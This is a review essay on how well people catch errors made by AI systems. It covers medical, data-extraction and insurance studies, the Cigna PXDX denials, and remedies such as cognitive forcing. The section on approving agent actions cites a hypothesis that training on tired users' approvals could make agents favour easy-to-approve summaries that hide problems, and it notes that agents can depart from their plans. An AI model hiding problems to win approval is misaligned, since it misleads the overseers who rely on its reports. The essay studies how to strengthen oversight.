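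With the AI labels, participants classified 81.5% of the recordings correctly in the first of four blocks and 58.3% in the last. From the second block onwards, they did better than the AI system alone but worse than participants did unaided. The unaided results come from half the group, who classified each recording before seeing its label. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings or tired listeners are unlikely to explain the decline.

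Every label in the last block was wrong, so the 58.3% of answers that were correct is also the share of errors caught. This is only modestly better than chance, because there were two possible answers and guessing at random would have caught about 50%.

Answering before seeing the label, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, 52.1% of these participants' final answers were correct, against 64.6% for those who saw the label first. Some had answered correctly after listening to the recording, then switched to a wrong answer once they saw the label. With 24 people in each group, this result is a reason to doubt the method in this setting, but other trials are needed to determine how well it works in general.

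After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Most participants therefore did not notice the decline, or at least did not report it, even though the AI system was wrong every time in one block.

The blocks always came in the same order, so the effect of a failing system is hard to separate from the effect of having used it for a while. The participants also had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. A doctor on a ward would have more information, but also less time and more distractions, and a real fault may be much subtler than one that makes the system get everything wrong.

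Sánchez describes an American system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. An individual reviewer can be expected to catch only so much, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and even a careful one would have struggled to work out these figures from her own cases.

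### Good advice that reviewers reject

The participants in the heart-sound experiment also changed labels that were right. In the first block, the AI system was right 90% of the time, but the participants spoiled more labels than they corrected, and their final labels were right only 81.5% of the time. Their false override rate, the share of right labels they changed, was between about 10%, if they never caught the system's mistakes, and about 21%, if they always did.

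Severe aortic stenosis is a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Doctors often miss its "low-gradient" form because the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than they expect in a severe case. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five American cardiologists each read 200 heart ultrasounds twice, once with an AI system's assessment and once without. An expert panel had agreed on the answers beforehand, and half the patients had severe disease.

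The AI system flagged all 100 severe cases, so a cardiologist who accepted every flag would have missed none. The five cardiologists found 79.4% of the severe cases on their own and 83.8% with the AI system, a difference that could be due to chance. They therefore rejected about one in six correct flags. In the low-gradient cases, where they most needed help, they rejected more than one in four. The AI system did cut their reading time by about 24%.

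The cardiologists had reason for some scepticism, because the system also flagged 18 of the 50 patients whom the panel had classified as having moderate disease. Accepting every flag would have meant 18 overstated diagnoses. Playford and colleagues defend these flags, arguing that the patients showed signs of heart damage and might benefit from a closer look. They hypothesise that the cardiologists rejected good advice out of habit and a lack of trust. All five cardiologists worked in one hospital. The company that makes the AI system sponsored the study, employs one of the authors and paid consulting fees to two others.

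Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) provide less direct evidence in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

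Some of the doctors may never have seen the answers behind the 92% score. Those answers came from a prompt that the researchers had developed and refined, while the doctors typed whatever they thought of asking. Many had little experience with the tool, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model once or never. The trial shows that access to a capable system does not guarantee its benefits, but a false override rate can't be calculated without knowing which correct suggestions the doctors saw and rejected.

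The 2024 study tested a model from 2023, and later results are more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more recent simulation study, cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. It also cites work suggesting larger gains when doctors receive training or when the system is part of a collaborative process. The 2024 result therefore does not establish a permanent limit on what doctors can do with AI.

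These losses extend beyond a few medical studies. In a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled the results of many experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison. A cardiologist who improves from 79% to 84% with help from a system that would have scored 91% alone would fail it, even though her patients are better off than before. A hospital that is not allowed to let an AI system diagnose by itself should care more about whether its doctors do better with the system than without it.

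### Where people and AI did better together

The strongest evidence comes from practice and is favourable. Sánchez reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to either AI-supported reading or standard reading, in which two radiologists read each image. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower. In both groups, readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

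The trial also counted cancers that appeared before the next screening, since readers may have overlooked some of them. The rate was no higher with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 without it). The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

AI also helped in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when an AI system marked suspicious spots on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it.

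The two trials show that a doctor with a good AI system can outperform a doctor without one, but neither counted how many AI errors the doctors caught or compared the doctors with an AI system working alone. That benefit is compatible with the laboratory results, because a system that misleads its users whenever it is wrong can still do more good than harm if it is usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

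An online experiment on data extraction shows that review can also make up for a poor system. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with one suggested value, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions and based the mistakes on those of a real language model.

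The score covered only the last seven tables, where three suggestions were right and four were wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected them all would have scored 57%. The participants scored between 66% and 68%, so their review clearly improved on the suggestions, but it beat rejecting everything by only about ten percentage points. The participants were paid online workers with no special knowledge of emissions reporting, and the study had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions.

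### What happens to AI drafts at work

Studies of real patient portals give a more reassuring impression than the simulation with planted errors, because clinicians edit nearly every AI draft they use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in primary care. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages. In the review's examples, they kept the pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest.

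This does not show that the catch rate is high. Nobody planted errors in these drafts, so nobody knows how many serious mistakes they contained or how many survived the editing. In the simulation, at least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft without removing the error.

Doctors at work could also ignore the drafts, and they ignored most of them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, the New York study, found that use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital system improved its prompts. A doctor who writes her own reply avoids any error in the draft without catching it. This protects the patient, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the drafts became good enough for doctors to use most of them. The errors in the drafts doctors do use may also be the hardest to see.

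One older study comes close to measuring a catch rate in practice. Many machines that record an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, also print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of traces that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught the error in about three quarters of cases and accepted it in the rest. In 10% of cases, the accepted error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

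### What the catch rate depends on

These catch rates differ too much for any one to serve as a general estimate. Four factors seem to explain much of the variation, though no study has tested them all together.

**Expertise.** Reviewers who know the subject tend to catch more errors. The most experienced radiologists caught 45.5% of wrong ratings and the least experienced 19.8%, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. It may also make reviewers less willing to accept good advice. The more experienced cardiologists in the valve study seemed less willing to follow the AI system, although with five readers the pattern was not statistically significant. An expert may therefore catch a larger share of wrong suggestions but also reject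 a larger share of correct ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how often the system is wrong.

**Type of error.** Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of mistake. Participants caught 82% of the values with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that were in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counted.

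The same gap in knowledge led participants to reject a correct suggestion. One company's table contained two versions of the same emissions figure, calculated by different methods, and only 21% of participants accepted the suggested value. People who don't understand a rule cannot reliably tell whether an AI system has followed it, and telling them to be more careful would not teach them the rule.

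Reviewers also often miss omissions, which, unlike a wrong digit, are not on the page to question. Three quarters of the doctors let the reply about the sick child go out without the urgent warning it needed, and the breast-screening readers missed most of the cancers that the AI had not flagged.

**Ease of verification.** Most of Beck and colleagues' online participants spotted a garbled number, but at least 13 of 20 doctors missed a typo in a medicine's name. One likely reason is that the online participants had only one number to check, with the source table on the same screen. The doctors had to read a whole message, and nothing directed them to the medicine's name.

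Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI has helped more with images than with difficult diagnoses. A radiologist can check a spot that AI has marked on a mammogram in seconds, but a doctor checking a fluent paragraph that proposes a diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach it herself. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

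The effort of rejecting a suggestion matters as well as the effort of checking it. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong values, which is the result the paper emphasises, but they also changed fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

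Of the participants who checked emissions figures, 1,230 had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI accepted more wrong values. According to the published abstract of *Bias in the Loop*, these attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors.

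An employer should be careful about recruiting sceptics because of this result. The sceptical participants also rejected more correct values, and the test favoured suspicion because four of its seven suggestions were wrong. With a system that is right nine times out of ten, the same suspicion could easily lose more right answers than it saves.

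## Why does review turn into rubber-stamping?

Most reviewers in these experiments saw no more than a few dozen cases and knew they were being studied. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of AI suggestions a day for years, nearly all of them right. The checks then weaken, partly for psychological reasons and partly because of how employers organise the work.

### Attention goes elsewhere

In research on automation, complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias and traces both largely to attention. People with several tasks attend to the ones that seem to need it, so they check a system less when it has been working well for a while.

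A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows the effect. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants noticed about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they noticed about 82%. Participants whose only task was to watch for faults did well in both conditions. So people could see the faults, but they watched less closely when the system's reliability was constant and they had other work to do. A clerk who answers the phone between approvals is in a similar position.

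Reviewers can reasonably check a good system less often than a bad one. But they rarely find out whether a case they skipped needed checking, so they can't tell when they have cut back too far. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice alone does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. This gives reason to doubt that the awareness of automation bias required by Article 14 of the AI Act is enough.

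### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who keeps looking is more likely to miss an error if errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. After many images without a tool, people tend to give up sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

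Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They also knew this session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

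Neither study involved AI errors, but looking for occasional mistakes among many correct AI suggestions is a similar task. If the percentages from the luggage experiment carried over, a reviewer checking 1,000 cases would catch 465 errors (93%) from a system that made 500, but only seven (70%) from a system that made ten. The better system would still be safer overall, because three errors would remain after review instead of 35. The experiments on AI suggestions included errors far more often than most real systems make them, so their catch rates are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday work.

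### The answer on the screen

A reviewer who sees the AI's suggestion first judges the case with an answer already in mind. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists use an AI tool to read animal X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

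This suggests that seeing the AI's answer first draws people towards it. It doesn't suggest that they would make fewer mistakes if they saw it later, because they then agreed less with correct findings too. In the experiment with heart sounds, doctors who answered first still switched to wrong labels afterwards, so a confident suggestion can evidently also change a judgement someone has already made.

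Well-written drafts are even more likely to be rubber-stamped. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Participants in their small user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time, and those who preferred ChatGPT's answers often liked how thorough and well written they were. Current systems make fewer programming mistakes than the early model tested in the study, but they write at least as well.

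References can be equally reassuring. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Mitchell and colleagues count fluent style and the presence of citations among the misleading shortcuts people use to judge AI output. Clear prose and full references are some evidence that a human author took care, because both take effort, but a language model can produce them as easily for a false statement as for a true one.

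### What employers reward

A reviewer who works eight hours without breaks can spend 9.6 minutes on each case if she has 50, but only 58 seconds if she has 500. A manager who assigns 500 cases may sincerely want careful review, but a reviewer who needs five minutes to read a file cannot provide it.

Debby Day, a doctor at the American health insurer Cigna, reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she fell behind because she checked the records. The recommendations came from nurses, not software, so her account shows how an employer can weaken review even without AI.

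Cigna set a "handle time" for each type of case. In early 2022, it was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, or 120 requests in an eight-hour day. More than 70 doctors could compare their output in a monthly spreadsheet. Day found errors that could have led to wrongful denials. One nurse had entered a newborn's mother as the patient, and another had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a plan that required her to raise her productivity score and warned that it might fire her if she failed.

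According to Day, colleagues kept up by pasting in the denial text that the nurse had prepared, which staff called "click and close". Day also asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell her. Doctors at Cigna could therefore see each month how fast they worked, without any comparable measure of how often they were wrong.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it did not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations. It said the handle time was an average, not a limit, and the spreadsheet mainly helped it plan staffing. It also argued that speed could not encourage denials, because approving every claim would be quicker. Another former Cigna doctor told Rucker and Armstrong that denials were quicker, because the nurses supplied the wording. Both could be right about different cases. A fully researched denial takes longer than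 an approval, but agreeing with a nurse who has already recommended denial and written the reasons takes less work than overruling her.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In autumn 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors who review claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum cited internal records showing that she had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023).

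The claim had gone through a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it accepted each one. The software compared every claim with the list and marked mismatches for denial. Former employees said that medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

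Cigna's system was much simpler than a modern AI system, but the doctors had the same role as a human in the loop, because the company needed their signature to deny a claim on medical grounds. The documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time. At the four minutes Cigna allotted to a request for advance approval, the same number of cases would have taken 20,000 hours.

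Cigna had a financial reason to add tests to the list. In 2014, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It listed the test after its staff estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so few of the system's mistakes would come back to the doctors who had signed off on them.

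Van Terheyden did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the blood test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

In its reply to ProPublica, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PXDX sped up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody missed treatment, since the reviews took place afterwards. In a filing for a later lawsuit, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint,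 Cigna (2025) denied that the system is an "algorithm".

The former Cigna executive who developed PXDX defended it on other grounds, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that requiring a doctor to review each one by hand would waste money. If a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor adds little by confirming that the codes don't match. But Cigna was denying claims as medically unnecessary, and van Terheyden's case shows that judging medical necessity from the codes alone could lead to the wrong answer.

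Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California law, which allows only licensed health professionals to make denials based on medical necessity. The court reasoned that the doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, could not even oversee the algorithm.

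The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so its ruling did not establish what the doctors did. The court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, also lost their remaining claims because Cigna produced evidence that PXDX had not handled their cases and they offered none in reply.

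Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. Later that month, the parties proposed a new timetable in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which the plaintiffs would file their request to represent a wider class of patients on 29 October 2026. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

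### What a low override rate can show

A low override rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly always. In the notation used earlier, where *a* is the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the reviewer overrides a share

(1 − *a*)*c* + *af*

of all suggestions. A perfect reviewer catches every error and changes nothing else, so her override rate is simply 1 − *a*. If the system is right 98% of the time, she will override 2% of its suggestions and agree with the rest.

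A careless reviewer can have the same override rate as a careful one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and two reviewers each override 20 suggestions, or 2%. The careful reviewer catches 16 of the errors and changes four correct suggestions. The careless one knows that his manager expects some disagreement, so he picks his 20 at random and catches an average of 0.4 errors.

An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is more suspicious, but only if there is reason to think the system made mistakes in them. The better evidence against Cigna is the reported time per case and the former employees' account that the doctors did not open the files. The time a review needs depends on the task, since a person can compare two short codes in a few seconds but cannot weigh a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds. A more direct test is to insert known errors into the cases and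 count how many the reviewers catch.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer with enough time may still fail because she can no longer do the work she is checking. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they do not practise, so the operator has to handle the hardest cases with the least preparation. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, and that the next generation will not have those skills.

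The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI has helped doctors find more adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

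The drop of six percentage points is large, but lost skill may not be the cause, because other things also changed between the two periods compared. The study included 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

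Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Doctors who had become used to the AI marking suspicious spots may have searched less actively when it was switched off. If so, a few weeks of unaided work might restore their performance, whereas a loss of skill would need retraining. To distinguish reduced effort from lost skill, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a longer period and then test all of them without it.

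A later randomised experiment supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with access to an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. The experiment covered only one short task and an immediate test, so the difference might shrink as people keep using the library. It also measured how well people learned a new skill, rather than whether they lost one they already had.

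### Approving what an agent does

AI agents combine these problems. A coding agent may ask permission to edit a file, then to run a command, then to install a package. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People who face a stream of permission requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

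Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may be harmless. A low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping for the same reason. The 93% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests users approved or how many harmless ones they refused.

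Some users stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and they may do some of their checking as they monitor. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when people trust its agents with more work.

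Monitoring an agent is also difficult because it can produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by trusting that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only the faults that someone thought to test for.

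They also describe how careless approval could make agents harder to supervise. Developers often use people's reactions to improve AI systems. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading further, the approval may count as a success, and training may then favour summaries that are easy to approve over those that reveal problems. This is their hypothesis about how several known tendencies could combine, and they do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

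The position paper draws much of its evidence from older forms of automation, chatbots and developers' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas a person supervising an agent has to authorise actions while it is still working. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. No study has yet followed people for long enough to measure whether they get better or worse at supervising agents.

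## What makes review work better, and how can it be tested?

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that vigilance alone is an unreliable safeguard and needs the support of better design. Some remedies change how the reviewer sees the AI suggestion, and others change the reviewer's job or add another check. More suspicious reviewers tend to catch more AI errors but also to override more correct suggestions, so trials are most useful when they report both rates.

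### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think for themselves, usually by having them record an answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the suggestion with their own reasoning.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested three forcing versions online. The 199 participants in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. In the forcing versions, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

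When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But participants without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all the meals, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, so forcing must have lost them about as many correct choices when the suggestion was right as it gained them when the suggestion was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets the result the same way.

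In the original study of cognitive forcing, participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they were not significantly less willing to use them often. Later papers often report a stronger dislike. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for instance, says that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Participants in the original study who liked the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so staff preference is a poor guide to which interface is safest.

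Time may be the larger cost. A 30-second wait on each of 500 cases would add more than four hours to a reviewer's day.

Cognitive forcing failed in the heart-sound experiment, where some doctors gave up correct first answers after seeing a wrong AI label. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors who answered first may have doubted themselves when the AI disagreed with them, because they had read that it was 96% accurate. As the AI got worse, these doctors became less confident in their first answers, although the answers were as accurate as before, and their trust in the AI fell more slowly.

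*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites another failure. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, studied people deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but users also disregarded correct advice more often.

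Forcing therefore seems to make people rely less on AI in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. That could still be worthwhile if the system is often wrong and its errors are serious. Schlicker and colleagues add that regularly answering unaided may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, an effect that a one-session trial cannot measure.

### Confidence signals

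A confidence signal is meant to direct attention to the suggestions most likely to be wrong. The most relevant trial is described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026), from the group that tested AI-trained doctors in Pakistan in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 72 doctors to diagnose six written cases with or without such signals. All the doctors had some AI training and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

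One group saw the advice alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light beside each piece of advice. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to have three language models rate their confidence in the advice and to set the colour by the average rating. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the ratings are 90%, 85% and 60%, the average is 78%, so the doctor sees a red light even though two of the ratings were fairly high.

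Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, according to the trial's abstract. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The score combines several parts of a diagnosis over all six cases, so it doesn't show how often doctors caught wrong advice or whether they rejected more of the correct advice. Because the accuracy figure and the lights always appeared together, the trial cannot show which of them helped.

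Such signals take reviewers little time to use, but they depend on the other models detecting the mistake. Models may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than the errors language models tend to make. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, so its ratings of ChatGPT-5.1's advice were hardly independent. If all three models missed the same error, a green light would appear beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than showing no light.

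Red warnings can also mislead reviewers. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, teachers gave lower grades to identical text when a report had highlighted ordinary sentences in red. In the meal experiment, telling participants how confident the AI was did not significantly change their performance. A hospital that adopts traffic lights should therefore check how its doctors respond to correct advice marked red as well as wrong advice marked green.

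### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation may help a reviewer check a suggestion or only make the suggestion more convincing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit, and check when it is worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task unaided.

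*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting AI diagnoses in a randomised experiment. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's real mistakes in place.

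| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 correct | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list spread errors the most, even though doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

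Radiologists did best when they saw step-by-step reasoning, but the table shows little sign that it helped them spot errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw only the diagnosis. Part of their advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason in steps. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for this. The benefit was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this also excluded the cases where the format mattered most. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

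Explanations are most likely to increase trust in a wrong answer when they give the reader nothing to check. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes experiments in which explanations led people to accept right and wrong AI answers alike. People became better at telling them apart when they had a source to look up or an inconsistency to notice. For the woman with nausea, a paragraph on why diet matters would make the draft more persuasive. A link to the medicine list in her record would let the doctor check the draft, although neither addition would supply the missing question about pregnancy.

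Longer explanations also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times the length of the bare diagnoses. If a hospital gives its radiologists no extra time for each case, they may read the conclusion and skip the reasoning.

Explanations and cognitive forcing are somewhat in tension. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came early but had little effect once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Holding back the AI's answer protects doctors from bad suggestions, but it may also keep them from benefiting from good ones.

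### Training and warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings reduced a biased AI system's influence on people's decisions in three experiments set in a medical context. Earlier research on automation had found that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Both results may be right, since people can probably remember a warning more easily during an experiment than over a year of routine approvals.

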